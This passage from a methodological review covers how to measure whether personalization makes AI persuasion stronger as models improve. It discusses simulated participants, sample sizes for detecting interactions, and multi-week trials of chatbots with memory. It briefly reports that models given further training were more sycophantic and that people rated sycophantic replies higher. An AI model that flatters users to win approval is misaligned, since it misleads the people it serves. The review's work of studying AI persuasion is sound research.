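|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | −0.96 | 0 |
| 70 billion parameters | −6.91 | −6.05 |

The richer profile added 0.96 points with the smaller model and 0.86 with the larger one, so there is no sign that the larger model made better use of it. But the published intervals imply a margin of error of nearly 6 points on the difference between these gains, so the larger model could have benefited substantially more or less than the smaller one.

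Kirk and colleagues mostly pool the four versions, calling the differences between them minimal. Ratings did differ little between the two kinds of profile, but people rated the larger model 6.0 points lower than the smaller one (95% interval 3.2 to 8.8). A footnote gives average ratings of 52 for demographic prompts and 59 for summaries, a gap that doesn't appear in the regression. Those averages match the two model sizes better than the two prompts.

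The 70-billion-parameter model's lower rating is hard to interpret because the experiment had no generic model of that size. The only generic model had 8 billion parameters, and the prompted models of that size scored about the same. The 70-billion model may have used personal information badly, or people may have liked its replies less whether or not it had a profile. The experiment therefore can't measure whether gains from personalization grow with model capability.

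It also measured what people like, which can differ from what changes their minds. The models with further training were more sycophantic, and people rated sycophantic replies higher, so a model could become better liked by arguing less. The design is also hard to apply to persuasion, because once one model has changed someone's mind on an issue, the next model starts with a participant who holds a different view. People can have several persuasive conversations only if each is about a separate issue.

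### Whether simulated people can fill the cells

A participant simulated by a language model costs far less than a real one, so researchers could in principle run all 16 cells with simulated participants. Kirk and colleagues tested how well this works by having GPT-4o simulate each of their participants, using that person's demographics, values and stated preferences. In one version, GPT-4o ranked the four models after reading the real person's conversations, and in the other it held the conversations itself.

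| | Picked the person's favorite model | Agreement with the person's ranking (1 = identical, 0 = chance) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o reading the real conversations | 40.1% | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o holding its own conversations | 32.3% | 0.11 |
| The person's own ratings | 68.8% | 0.57 |

Random guessing would pick the favorite 25% of the time. The simulated participants did much better on averages. The overall strength of the four models, estimated from the rankings, correlated with the human results at 0.98 or 0.99, but this is based on only four models, two of which were clearly ahead. When GPT-4o read the real conversations, it ranked the model trained on pooled preferences above the individually trained one, reversing the human order. It got the large differences right but not the small benefit of knowing the individual, which a study of personalization needs to measure.

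The simulated participants also revealed more about themselves than real people did (3.93 versus 2.54 on a ten-point scale) and were far more likely to repeat details from their profiles word for word (3.62 versus 1.36). In a persuasion experiment, this would give the generic model much of the profile during the conversation and make the measured gain from personalization too small.

Other features of simulation push the gain up. *Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on simulated clients in debates, psychological counseling and everyday requests for help. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the clients according to written profiles and also scored how far each had been persuaded, from 1 to 9. Showing the persuading model the client's profile raised the average score by 18.24%. This can't be compared with the 5% in the British experiments, because the score for little or no persuasion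 is 1 rather than 0. The gain may also be too high, because the persuader saw the same text that told the client how to behave. Real people's reactions depend on many things that no profile contains.

For two persuading models, Han and colleagues also compared several sources of profiles, including two models that inferred the profile during the conversation. These are average scores over the three tasks:

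| Profile given to the persuader | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.05 | 4.47 |
| The client's true profile | 4.80 | 5.30 |
| A very different client's profile | 3.74 | 4.56 |
| Inferred by DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.21 | 4.85 |
| Inferred by a specially trained 4B model | 4.26 | 5.05 |

With true profiles, the gain grew only slightly, from 0.75 with the weaker persuader to 0.83 with the stronger one. With profiles from the specially trained model, it grew from 0.21 to 0.58, even though the profiles were about equally accurate for both persuaders. The stronger persuader may be better at working with imperfect profiles. The small trained model also built more useful profiles than the much larger DeepSeek model, so general capability is a poor guide to how well a model builds profiles.

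These results are good hypotheses to test on people, but weak evidence about people. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the client, the judge and one of the persuaders, so its scores may partly reflect how well it responds to its own style. The researchers also told the simulated clients to be stubborn because language models are too easy to influence, so the level of persuasion partly depends on those instructions. Their check against real people used five participants and 50 conversations. Scores for matched real and simulated conversations correlated at 0.45 to 0.50, but the check didn't test whether a profile helps as much with people as with simulated clients.

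*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) validates simulation more directly, by showing language models the same arguments that people had read and comparing the models' changes of opinion with changes the people confirmed. To justify filling cells with simulated results, a simulation would have to pass a harder version of this test and reproduce how the gain among humans grows with richer profiles and newer models. A bias that was the same in every cell would cancel out when cells are compared, but the bias may well change with the profile or the persuading model.

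Researchers could test a simulation by running simulated participants in all 16 cells and real people in the six essential ones, then comparing how personalization gains grow across the cells they share. Until a simulation passes this test, it is best used before the human study to find prompts that make personalized replies longer, models that refuse to use a profile, and summaries that leave out most of what the chats contained.

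## How many participants the comparison needs

Each cell in the comparison needs real participants, and the growth in personalization gains may be only a fraction of a point. Whether a study can detect that growth depends on the standard error, which measures how much an estimate would vary by chance if researchers repeated the study with new participants.

### From one difference to a difference of differences

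Suppose N people talk with one model, half of them in a personalized group and half in the generic arm. Let σ be the residual standard deviation, the spread in final opinions that remains after the analysis accounts for starting opinions. The average of N/2 people has a variance of σ²/(N/2). Subtracting one average from the other adds their variances, so the standard error of the gain is

√[σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)] = 2σ/√N

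Growth between two models takes four groups of N/4 people. The estimate is one gain minus another, which combines four averages:

√[4 × σ²/(N/4)] = 4σ/√N

With the same total number of people, the estimate of growth therefore has twice the standard error of the estimate of the gain. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so estimating growth as precisely as the gain takes four times as many people.

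Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. In the usual 5% two-sided test, an estimate is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% power, the true effect must be about 2.8 standard errors from zero, which is the 1.96 needed to reach the threshold plus another 0.84 so that 80% of estimates fall beyond it.

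### The sixteen-times rule and its critics

Gelman (2018), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, combines this arithmetic with an assumption about size. If an interaction is as large as the main effect, detecting it takes four times the sample. If it is half as large, the study must also detect a smaller effect, which adds another factor of four. Here the main effect is the average gain across both models, and the interaction is the growth. These examples all have an average gain of 0.4 points:

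| Gain with older model | Gain with newer model | Growth | Sample needed, relative to detecting the average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 16 times |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 4 times |
| 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | The same |
| −0.4 | 1.2 | 1.6 | A quarter |

In a follow-up to *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, Gelman defends the first row as a default because a treatment with a meaningful main effect usually has fairly similar effects across groups. He accepts that other cases need smaller multiples.

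Some researchers get different multiples from the same arithmetic. Muralidharan and colleagues get eight instead of sixteen because they compare the interaction with the effect in one baseline condition, an estimate that uses only half the participants in a four-group study. The research methods blog Data Colada gives its multiples per group. If a first study finds an effect and a second tests whether some condition removes it completely, the second needs twice as many people in each group and, because it has twice as many groups, four times as many in total. Keeping the groups the same size would cut power from 80% to 51%. If the condition removes only 70% of the effect, each group has to be four times as large as in the first study.

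MRC CBU's *Is it really difficult to detect interactions?* argues that interactions are not inherently harder to detect. In its simulation of 40 people in four groups, the interaction and both main effects each had about 35% power. All three comparisons add two group averages and subtract the other two, so they contain the same amount of noise. But the simulation also gave all three the same standardized coefficient. With its coding of the conditions, this makes the difference between the two gains twice the average gain. Gelman's formula also gives equal power in that case, which is the third row of the table. The two sides agree on the mathematics but disagree about how large interactions usually are.

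The fourth row is a crossover, in which profiles hurt with one model and help with the other. Daniël Lakens, a psychologist who writes about research methods, notes that crossovers often have larger effects and so can need smaller samples. Either of the last two rows could fit personalization, since a weak model may be unable to use a profile or may use it clumsily. But a study with only enough participants to detect those patterns would probably miss the slower growth in the first two rows.

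### Sample sizes for a gain of 0.43 points

Hackenburg and colleagues measured an average gain of 0.43 points on a 0–100 scale. If the residual standard deviation is 20 points, making a gain of that size equal to 2.8 standard errors requires (2.8 × 2 × 20 / 0.43)², or about 68,000 people split between two groups. Detecting growth of 0.43 points in the gain requires (2.8 × 4 × 20 / 0.43)², or about 272,000 people split among four groups.

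The required sample size grows with the square of the assumed spread. A 95% interval is 3.92 standard errors wide, so the published interval for the gain, 0.22 to 0.64, implies a standard error of about 0.107. If that estimate comes from roughly 75,000 persuasive conversations, half of them personalized, the spread in the British studies was closer to 15 points than 20.

| What the study should detect | People needed if σ = 20 | People needed if σ = 15 |
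|---|---|---|
| A gain of 0.43 (two groups) | 68,000 | 38,000 |
| Growth of 1.0 (four groups) | 50,000 | 28,000 |
| Growth of 0.43 (four groups) | 272,000 | 153,000 |
| Growth of 0.215 (four groups) | 1,087,000 | 611,000 |

### Why other studies plan for fewer people

Most experiments on AI persuasion are far smaller because they plan for much larger effects. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) crossed human and AI outreach with informational and persuasive messages, and calculated that 450 people per group would give 90% power to detect the interaction. Its pretest suggested an interaction of 0.40 on a scale with a standard deviation of 1.2. An equivalent interaction would be about 6.7 points on a scale with a residual spread of 20 points, more than fifteen times the British gain.

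*AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) compared personalized with generic letters about climate change. The study was designed to detect a difference of about 0.13 standard deviations, or 2.6 points if the standard deviation is 20, but it had only 480 people in the personalized group and 515 in the generic one. By the formula above, groups of that size give 80% power only for gains of about 3.6 points or more.

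Studies in neighboring fields usually have low statistical power. *Quantitative Political Science Research is Greatly Underpowered* (Arel-Bundock, Briggs and colleagues, 2022) collected more than 16,000 hypothesis tests and found a median power of about 10%. In psychology, *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* reviewed 159 studies and found a median power of 18% to detect interactions of typical size.

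Small pilot studies can't supply the missing number. *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation* (Gelman, Krefman and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical pilot with 200 patients in which 94% of the treated group and 90% of the control group survive. The estimated benefit is 4 percentage points, with a standard error of 4. If the true benefit is 1 point, a study sized to detect the pilot's estimate will be 16 times too small. It will be about 250 times too small to detect an interaction of half a point.

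They suggest starting from the people for whom a treatment works as intended. If it adds X for them, effects among everyone it reaches might range from zero to X and average X/2. If it reaches only half the sample, the overall average is X/4. A researcher who thinks a good profile adds 2 points when it leads the model to a better argument should therefore plan for an average gain of about 0.5 points, close to the British result.

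### Significant results that are too large

Suppose the gain in the British studies had doubled from about 0.287 points in the weaker half of the models to 0.573 in the stronger half. The average would still be 0.43, and the growth would be about 0.287. Because each half has only half the data, its gain would have a standard error of 0.107 × √2, or about 0.15. The difference between the two gains would have a standard error of 0.107 × 2, or about 0.214. The true growth would then be only 1.34 standard errors from zero, so a test would have about 27% power to detect it.

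This calculation assumes both halves are equally precise, and an uneven split would give less power. The comparison between open and developer-trained models nearly meets this assumption, since its interval of −0.30 to 0.56 implies a standard error of 0.22. Detecting a doubling with 80% power would take about 4.4 times as much data. With the existing data, growth would have to be about 0.6 points to be detected with the same power.

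A test with 27% power usually misses the growth, and overstates it when the result is significant. In this example, the true growth is 0.287 points, but an estimate must reach 0.42 to be significant. Significant estimates would average about 0.55, nearly twice the true growth.

Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call this factor the exaggeration ratio. It is the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect. The ratio is only 1.12 at 80% power but becomes a problem below 50% power. Below 10%, significant estimates also often have the wrong sign. A study with 80% power to detect the average gain has only 10% power to detect growth in the gain that is half as large as that average. Its significant estimates of that growth would average more than three times the true growth.

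The same calculation can help judge a finished study if the assumed true effect comes from evidence outside the study. The DeepSeek experiment on genetically modified food found a significant gain of about 3 points on a 0–100 scale, with a standard error of about 1.5. If the true gain was 0.43 points, the comparison had about 6% power. At that power, significant results would be about eight times too large on average, and one in five would have the wrong sign.

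Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as a "rhetorical tool"*, argues that the exaggeration ratio helps neither to design studies nor to interpret them, and would rather teach researchers to look at the smallest estimate that could be significant. Gelman replies there that he still recommends calculating the ratio, and that nobody should collect data before simulating the study. Both methods show the same problem with the British data, where the smallest significant estimate, 0.42 points, is larger than a doubling of the gain would produce.

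### Power for differences between people

Researchers may also want to know whose gain is largest, or whether gains vary at all. These questions need separate calculations.

The simplest case is a moderator (a trait that might change the gain) that the researchers name in advance. Comparing the gain between two equal groups, such as older and younger people, takes as many participants as comparing it between two models. If one group contains a share p of the participants, the standard error is 2σ/√[N·p(1 − p)]. Testing a trait that 10% of people have therefore takes about 2.8 times as many participants as testing one that half have. The study needs still more participants if the moderator is measured with error, as it is with a short personality questionnaire.

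Testing whether growth in the personalization gain differs between two groups is a three-way interaction, which requires eight cells and doubles the standard error again, to 8σ/√N. Detecting a difference of 0.43 points would take about 1.1 million people. Data Colada calls two-way interactions ambitious when each person is in only one cell, and considers three-way interactions close to infeasible.

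Researchers can also estimate how much individual gains vary without naming a trait. Nobody's own gain is observable, but varied gains can spread out the final opinions in the personalized group. Suppose individual gains have a standard deviation of 3 points and are unrelated to the opinions people would have reached with the generic model. The variance of final opinions then rises from 400 to 409, and a test comparing the two groups' variances needs about 127,000 people in total for 80% power. But the variance may not rise at all if profiles help most where the generic model does worst, so equal variances don't rule out large variation in gains.

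Repeating the conversations with each person avoids that assumption. If everyone has two personalized and two generic conversations on separate issues, each person provides two estimates of their gain. The covariance of these two estimates across people measures how much stable gains vary from person to person. If the errors in the four conversations are independent, detecting the same 3-point variation requires about 63,000 people, or more than 250,000 conversations.

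Machine learning can search for the traits that predict how much a person gains. A causal forest, for example, builds many decision trees that divide people by their traits, choosing the divisions that best separate large effects from small ones. It then averages the trees to predict an effect for each person. The traits must be measured before the conversation, and researchers must test the predictions on new people. One test compares the gain among new people with above-average predictions with the gain among the rest. This is again a difference between two differences, so confirming a gap of 0.43 points takes 272,000 people in addition to those used for the search.

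Even a confirmed gap doesn't prove that tailoring helps, because everyone might still respond best to the same message. *A Statistical Test for the Benefits of Personalizing Interventions* (Li and Brunskill, 2026) presents a test of whether an individualized rule beats the best single option. The test divides the data into several parts, learns the rule and the best option on some of them, and evaluates both on another. It then rotates the parts and repeats the process with new random divisions, because a single division can mislead. For example, earlier analyses of a depression trial had found no benefit from individualized treatment, but a simple half-and-half split of the trial's data showed a significant benefit in 8% of random divisions.

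The test detected a benefit from choosing jokes based on 48,447 users' ratings of other jokes (0.134 on a five-point scale). It detected none from choosing among behavioral interventions for 199,517 online students, where the estimated benefit was 0.18 percentage points of course completion, plus or minus 0.26. Li and Brunskill conclude that any benefit would be very small. But in their other examples, the number after "plus or minus" appears to be one standard error. If that is also true here, a benefit of up to about 0.7 points remains possible, in courses that only about 10% of students typically finish.

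The test needs a fixed list of options, and Li and Brunskill say it doesn't yet cover ads that AI writes for each individual. Researchers could still apply it to the eight persuasion strategies in the British studies to see whether choosing a strategy for each person works better than telling the model to use facts and evidence with everyone.

### Ways to reduce the sample

**Starting opinions.** If starting opinions explain 45% of the variance in final opinions, as *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) assumed in planning a persuasion trial, adjusting for them cuts the required sample by 45%. This requires asking participants one extra question, although people who have just stated an opinion may be more reluctant to change it. Hackenburg and colleagues already made this adjustment, and the examples above assume it, so a new study can't apply the reduction again.

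Four conversations with one person, each on a different issue, provide more information than one conversation but less than single conversations with four people, because one person's results tend to resemble each other. Within-person designs go further by giving each participant both personalized and generic conversations, so that stable differences between people cancel. Different participants can still use different models. According to MRC CBU, varying one factor within people also makes estimates of its interactions more precise, and here the interaction is the growth in the gain from personalization.

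The table shows how many participants the comparison needs to detect growth of 0.43 points when σ is 20 and the residuals from one person's conversations correlate at 0.2.

| Design | People | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| One conversation each | 272,000 | 272,000 |
| Four conversations each, all personalized or all generic | 109,000 | 435,000 |
| One personalized and one generic conversation each | 109,000 | 217,000 |
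| Two personalized and two generic conversations each | 54,000 | 217,000 |

Participants may get tired or learn to recognize persuasion, and a conversation that mentions someone's job may change how they read the next one. Randomizing the order balances these effects between conditions but doesn't remove them. Power calculations should also allow for effects that vary between people and issues. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* calculated that 750 people giving six responses each would give about 85% power to detect a small interaction between writer and personalization. But its simulation let average donations vary between people and charities while keeping the effect of personalization constant, so the true power could be lower.

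In the hypothetical four-by-four experiment, detecting the interaction takes about 140,000 participants if they are spread evenly over all 16 cells. It takes about 50,000 if the experiment tests only the oldest and newest models, each with no profile and with chat summaries, because the personalization gain grows by a full point between these extremes. However, this smaller design can't show the shape of the growth because it leaves out the middle cells.

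If the study uses the corner cells and gives each person one personalized and one generic conversation, the requirement falls to about 20,000 people, roughly the size of the third British study (19,812). Detecting growth of 0.2 points would still take about 500,000 people.

Twenty laboratories with 13,600 participants each could together detect growth of 0.43 points, though each would have only about 10% power alone. Every laboratory should run all four cells with the same model versions, so that differences between the laboratories' participants cancel out of the estimate. The laboratories also need to agree in advance to report every result, since pooling only the significant ones would exaggerate the growth. If growth really differs between laboratories or between models, adding participants at each laboratory won't remove that variation.

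In the simulations for *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?*, one-sided tests raised power by 21%. But a one-sided test for growth can't detect a decline in the personalization gain.

### Making a null result informative

A nonsignificant result may mean that the gain isn't growing or that the study was too small. To tell these apart, researchers need to set the smallest growth worth detecting, called the smallest effect of interest, before they collect data.

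Choosing the threshold is partly a value judgment. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) set its threshold at a 25% reduction in a model's persuasiveness, and states that it has "no scientific justification for this number". A better basis is a decision that the result could change. Suppose a regulator would limit assistants' access to past chats only if newer models gained at least 0.43 points more from those chats than older models do. The natural threshold is then growth of 0.43 points, even if the researchers cannot recruit enough participants to detect it.

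The study can then test the hypothesis that growth is at least that large. Rejecting it at the 5% level requires the estimate plus 1.645 standard errors to fall below the threshold. If the true growth is zero, 80% power requires the threshold to be about 2.49 standard errors above zero. These are the samples needed for four groups with σ at 20:

| Smallest growth of interest | People needed to detect growth of that size | People needed to show that growth is smaller, if it is really zero |
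|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50,000 | 40,000 |
| 0.43 | 272,000 | 214,000 |
| 0.2 | 1,256,000 | 989,000 |

The last column is optimistic because it assumes no growth. If true growth is half the threshold, the study needs four times as many people to show that growth is below the threshold.

An equivalence test also rules out a decline of the same size. For a threshold of 0.43 points, this raises the requirement from 214,000 participants to about 296,000. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* planned an equivalence test with 89.4% power if the true effect was zero. A minimum-effect test checks whether growth is larger than the threshold, not just larger than zero. Mesquida's *A hands-on guide to a priori power analysis* covers both kinds of test.

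Growth can also be statistically significant but negligible. If the interval for growth runs from 0.1 to 0.3 points, the gain is growing, but by less than the regulator's threshold. In the British data, the difference between the gains of developer-trained and open models is 0.13 points, with an upper limit of about 0.49 in the one-sided test. This is evidence against growth of half a point between the two groups, but it doesn't quite rule out growth of 0.43.

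## Running trials over weeks with assistants that remember

An assistant with memory builds its profile of a person one conversation at a time. By the twentieth conversation it has more data about the person, but the person is also more practiced and familiar with it. If it persuades better by then, any of these changes could be the reason.

*From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested a companion chatbot with 19 people for 14 days. The chatbot carried personal details and corrections from one session to the next, and its average helpfulness rating rose from 4.94 out of 7 in the first week to 5.14 in the second. But nine participants had also changed how they talked to it, for example by stating their emotions explicitly. One participant couldn't tell whether the model had improved or "I interacted with it better", and the researchers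 had no comparison group to separate the two effects. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) has the same limitation, because its chatbot retrieved each participant's earlier chats from the second session on.

### Separating memory from exposure

The simplest solution is to switch memory on for a random half of the participants and give everyone the same schedule of conversations. Both groups then get equal practice, and the difference between them at any session is the gain from memory. If the difference widens over the weeks, the gain is growing, but this could be because the assistant has more data or because people are getting used to an assistant that remembers them.

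Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, propose a design that can separate these explanations. They focus mainly on doctors who repeatedly get advice from an algorithm. Of the 274 randomized trials of such tools they reviewed, only 51 considered whether people's behavior changes with repeated use. In their design, some people have the tool throughout, some never have it, and other groups start or stop using it at random dates.

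The table applies the idea to memory, with invented results from a persuasive test conversation in session 20. Their design did not include the last group.

| Group | Persuasive effect in session 20 |
|---|---|
| Memory never on | 9.0 |
| Memory always on | 10.0 |
| Memory first switched on in session 20, with records of the first 19 sessions | 9.6 |
| Memory on for 19 sessions, then erased | 9.2 |
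| No earlier sessions | 8.0 |

Memory adds 1.0 points in total (10.0 − 9.0). Of this, 0.6 (9.6 − 9.0) comes from the stored data, for people whose assistant has never remembered them before. The other 0.4 (10.0 − 9.6) comes from weeks of experience with an assistant that remembers, which Wang and Baiocchi call habituation. Erasing the memory leaves an advantage of 0.2 points over never having had it. Repeated exposure without memory adds 1.0 (9.0 − 8.0). A study that gave everyone memory and compared the first session with the last would measure a rise of 2.0 points, twice the gain from memory.

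Each of these comparisons can fail. The group with a late start has the right amount of data only if the system secretly kept records from the beginning. Even then, the records may contain less, because people may reveal less to an assistant that forgets. Erasing a memory can also distort the results, because people may notice and be annoyed. Twelve of the 19 people in the study by Quan and colleagues noticed the companion forgetting things, and one complained of having to "list it all over again". The group with no earlier sessions measures the effect of exposure only if a computer assigns people to it at random and they have their test conversation in the same week as everyone else. It can't measure the effect of memory, since the assistant has nothing to remember.

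Researchers can also fill the memory on day one, using a questionnaire or the person's chats with another assistant. The amount of data then stays constant as people spend more time with the assistant, so more data can't explain a widening gap. But a questionnaire doesn't capture the same information as a conversation, and people may react differently to an assistant that already has information about them when they first use it.

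The most direct way to test whether gains grow with more data is to vary how much of its memory the assistant can use. Each participant has 19 conversations with the assistant. In the 20th, the assistant is randomly assigned to see only the last conversation, the last five or all 19. Every group has had the same number of conversations, so differences between the groups show the effect of the extra data.

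The same approach works for comparing model generations. One model conducts the first 19 conversations, and then either an older or a newer model takes over with identical records. This stops the stronger model from building a richer profile by asking better questions. If the early conversations use a third model, separate from the two being compared, every participant switches models, so the switch itself can't favor either group.

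Switching memory on or off at random for each session would require fewer participants. But Wang and Baiocchi show that randomizing each decision separately gives biased results when earlier exposure changes later behavior, for example when people come to rely on a tool or start ignoring its alerts. Someone who trusts an assistant because it remembered them in one session may still trust it in the next, when its memory is off.

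A trial of an assistant with memory can use a placebo memory as a control, much as a trial of profiles can use an irrelevant profile. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), an audit of which news outlets AI agents cite, gave six models a memory about a houseplant. This memory did not detectably change their citations, but memories about political identity or preferred outlets did. The audit tested only models, but in a persuasion trial with people, an assistant that remembers only a participant's houseplant would show how much of the gain comes simply from being remembered.

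### Five days of advice from Google DeepMind's chatbots

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, combined two of these designs in a trial at Google DeepMind. Participants talked with a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. Topics included setting boundaries and planning a difficult conversation. Everyone first completed a long survey about their personality, values, politics, life events and hobbies, and a computer then assigned them to one of three conditions:

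- **Control:** the chatbot kept no information between sessions.
- **Memory:** the chatbot received a summary of all earlier sessions, updated each night.
- **Survey:** the chatbot received the same summary of the person's survey answers every day.

The analysis covers 4,960 conversations from the 992 people who completed all five days and passed at least one of two attention checks.

Most of the change over the five days happened in all three groups. People's sense of closeness to the chatbot rose by 0.15 points per session on a seven-point scale. They also found it more competent and more useful, and described their conversations as deeper. None of these trends differed detectably between the groups, although participants in both personalized conditions clearly noticed the personalization. Akbulut and colleagues therefore attribute the changes mainly to repeated exposure. But the comparison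 across days isn't randomized, and participants also discussed a new topic and answered the same questions again each day.

The groups differed most clearly in whether people would act on the chatbot's advice, which they rated from 1 to 7 after each session. On the first day, both personalized groups gave lower ratings than the control group. The day-five figures below are derived from the published trends.

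| Condition | Difference from control, day one | Difference from control, day five |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | −0.34 | −0.26 |
| Survey | −0.39 | −0.19 |

The paper reports the first-day differences as 0.35 and 0.41 standard deviations. It divides each difference by the variation left after accounting for stable differences between people, which makes effects look larger. Measured against the full spread of ratings, the differences are about a quarter of a standard deviation.

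Akbulut and colleagues suggest that advice may feel intrusive when a chatbot seems to know someone before they have built any rapport. That could explain the survey result, but the memory condition had no memories on day one. It did have the same tailoring instructions as the survey condition, which a footnote in the paper names as a possible cause. These instructions told the model that it was a personalized assistant with access to the user's context and that very few of its responses should be generic. The published prompt for the personalized conditions also tells the model to match the user's tone and avoid escalating emotions, while the published control prompt does not. A group that received the instructions but whose memory stayed empty throughout would have shown whether the instructions were the cause.

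The first day can partly substitute for that missing group. If the instructions had the same effect every day, any change in the gap between the memory and control groups came from the accumulating memories or from people getting used to them. The gap shrank by about 0.08 points by day five, with an interval from roughly −0.12 to 0.28, and the upper limit is almost 5 points on a 0–100 scale. The trial found no clear growth in this outcome, but it could easily have missed growth several times as large as the personalization gain in the British experiments.

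The trial was designed to detect larger effects. Its smallest effect of interest was 0.30 standard deviations, and its target was 380 people per condition, which simulations showed would give at least 90% power. About 330 per condition finished. With a standard deviation of 20 points, an effect of 0.30 would be 6 points, about 14 times the British gain of 0.43 points.

Memory may also have led people to share more. Akbulut and colleagues used a Gemini model to count the feelings, opinions, experiences and personal facts in participants' messages. The count rose by 0.156 per session in the control group and by 0.252 in the memory group, about 60% faster (p = 0.011 for the difference). Averaged over the trial, the count was 3.34 with memory and 3.04 without, a difference that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). People didn't report sharing more when asked directly. If the result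 holds up, people tell an assistant more when it remembers, which gives it more to remember. An experiment that gives the model a fixed profile would miss this growth.

A final task came closer to measuring influence on behavior. Participants listed uses for a paperclip and could take suggestions from an AI assistant, some of which were physically impossible. Neither personalized group accepted more impossible suggestions than the control group did. The memory group accepted about 0.5 more plausible suggestions (p = 0.027), but this difference could be due to chance, because the analysis was exploratory and the researchers didn't correct it for the number of tests they ran. The advice ratings and disclosure counts were also exploratory, and of these the researchers corrected only the averaged disclosure comparison.

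By the end, people in the control and memory groups had become less comfortable asking friends and experts for advice, but people in the survey group had not. The effects of personalization can therefore depend on where the information comes from, which is a reason to include both a remembered and a supplied profile in a persuasion trial.

### Four weeks with and without chat history

An earlier trial led by Hannah Rose Kirk, who also led PRISM-X, ran longer and had about twice as many people. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) recruited 2,028 adults in the United Kingdom to talk with a version of Llama 3.1 70B for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The trial mainly aimed to study chatbots that behave like friends. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activations to make it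 warmer or colder, at five levels. They also randomized whether people discussed personal matters or British policy, and whether the model could use their chat history. When it could, GPT-4o summarized each day's conversation and later condensed the summaries by week.

Participants with chat history gave an average rating of 83.6 out of 100 when asked whether the AI seemed to remember earlier conversations, compared with 33.0 for those without. The history had no detectable effect on how likeable, engaging or helpful they found the model, or on their emotional and social health after the month. It did move them 2.98 points toward seeing the AI as a friend instead of a tool, on a 100-point scale (95% interval 0.47 to 5.50), and raised their ratings of how conscious AI seems by 4.53 points. A warm personality had a larger effect on the friend scale, at 14.48 points. Warm models also seemed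 more personalized to people whose chatbot had no memory, so researchers who rely on participants' impressions of being known could mistake friendliness for use of personal data.

In a second study, run for comparison, 1,506 people had one session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. At the end of each study, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and the odds that they did so were about twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single conversation. Kirk and colleagues don't treat this comparison as causal because people weren't randomly assigned to the two studies. Both studies drew on the same pool, but people who sign up for a month of daily chats may differ from those who sign up for one chat. The memory setting also had no earlier conversations to draw on in the single-session study.

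Neither trial has reported any effect on political persuasion, and neither varied the model generation. Akbulut and colleagues didn't measure political opinions. Kirk and colleagues had people rate their support for a policy proposal before and after conversations in which the model argued for it. They also included weekly tasks on moral dilemmas and charitable giving, but they leave these results for a separate manuscript.

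Those unpublished results would be the closest evidence yet on whether memory makes an assistant more persuasive over time. About 1,000 people each had around 19 conversations about policy with an assistant, which had memory for roughly half of the people. With a residual standard deviation of 20 points and a correlation of 0.2 between one person's conversations, a study of this size could detect an average gain of about 1.7 points and growth of about 1.5 points between the first and second halves of the month. It would probably miss a gain as small as 0.43 points. The study also used a model from 2024.

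### Dropout, outside chatbots and updates

Longer trials tend to lose more participants. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) invited Italian adults to four weekly conversations with one of four randomly assigned models. Of the 2,644 people who registered, 814 completed all four weeks and 770 passed the quality checks. The study asked people how much their opinion had changed instead of measuring it before and after, and it had no group without conversations, so it is better suited to describing how such conversations develop than to measuring their effect.

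The two trials with daily sessions kept far more people. Akbulut and colleagues lost 9.75% of those who completed the first day, and Kirk and colleagues lost about 9% of those who had at least one session. Neither found that dropout differed between conditions, but a difference too small to detect could still bias the estimate of a small gain. Suppose 95% of the group without memory finishes and 94% of the group with memory does. If the extra people who stayed in the group without memory were the most or the least persuaded in it, removing them would shift that group's average by about 0.6 points, assuming opinions have a standard deviation of 20. If dropout differed by five percentage points, the shift could be about 2.3 points.

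This calculation gives the worst case, and researchers should report it beside the main estimate. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) shows the full set of checks. It compared how many people returned for the follow-up in each condition, gave more weight to returners who resembled those who had left, and calculated bounds like the ones above. The best protection is to keep measuring everyone's opinions, even after they stop chatting. Kirk and colleagues let people miss one session a week, while the DeepMind trial removed anyone who missed a day.

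Participants also use other chatbots during the trial, some with their own memory, which tends to make the groups more alike. Akbulut and colleagues reran their analyses with an adjustment for how often people said they used AI elsewhere, and the main conclusions held. They used each person's earliest answer, which is sensible because the trial could change later use. But adjusting for frequency doesn't show whether someone asked ChatGPT about the same topic that evening. Researchers running a persuasion trial should ask about this at the end and choose issues that people are unlikely to look up. People can also make up for an assistant's missing memory by repeating what they said the day before, so researchers should check the control group's transcripts for repeated details.

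A model update in the middle of a trial is harder to handle. Wang and Baiocchi assume a tool that stays fixed, and they note that many generative models fall outside their framework. Kirk and colleagues used an open model, which they could keep unchanged. If a commercial assistant changes for everyone in week three, the groups with and without memory are still comparable on any given day. But a gain that widens after week three might come from the new model instead of the additional data. Starting participants in different weeks helps, because the update then reaches them at different points in their own trial. If the company can keep a random half of participants on the old version, the trial can also compare model generations, with both versions using memories collected in the same way.

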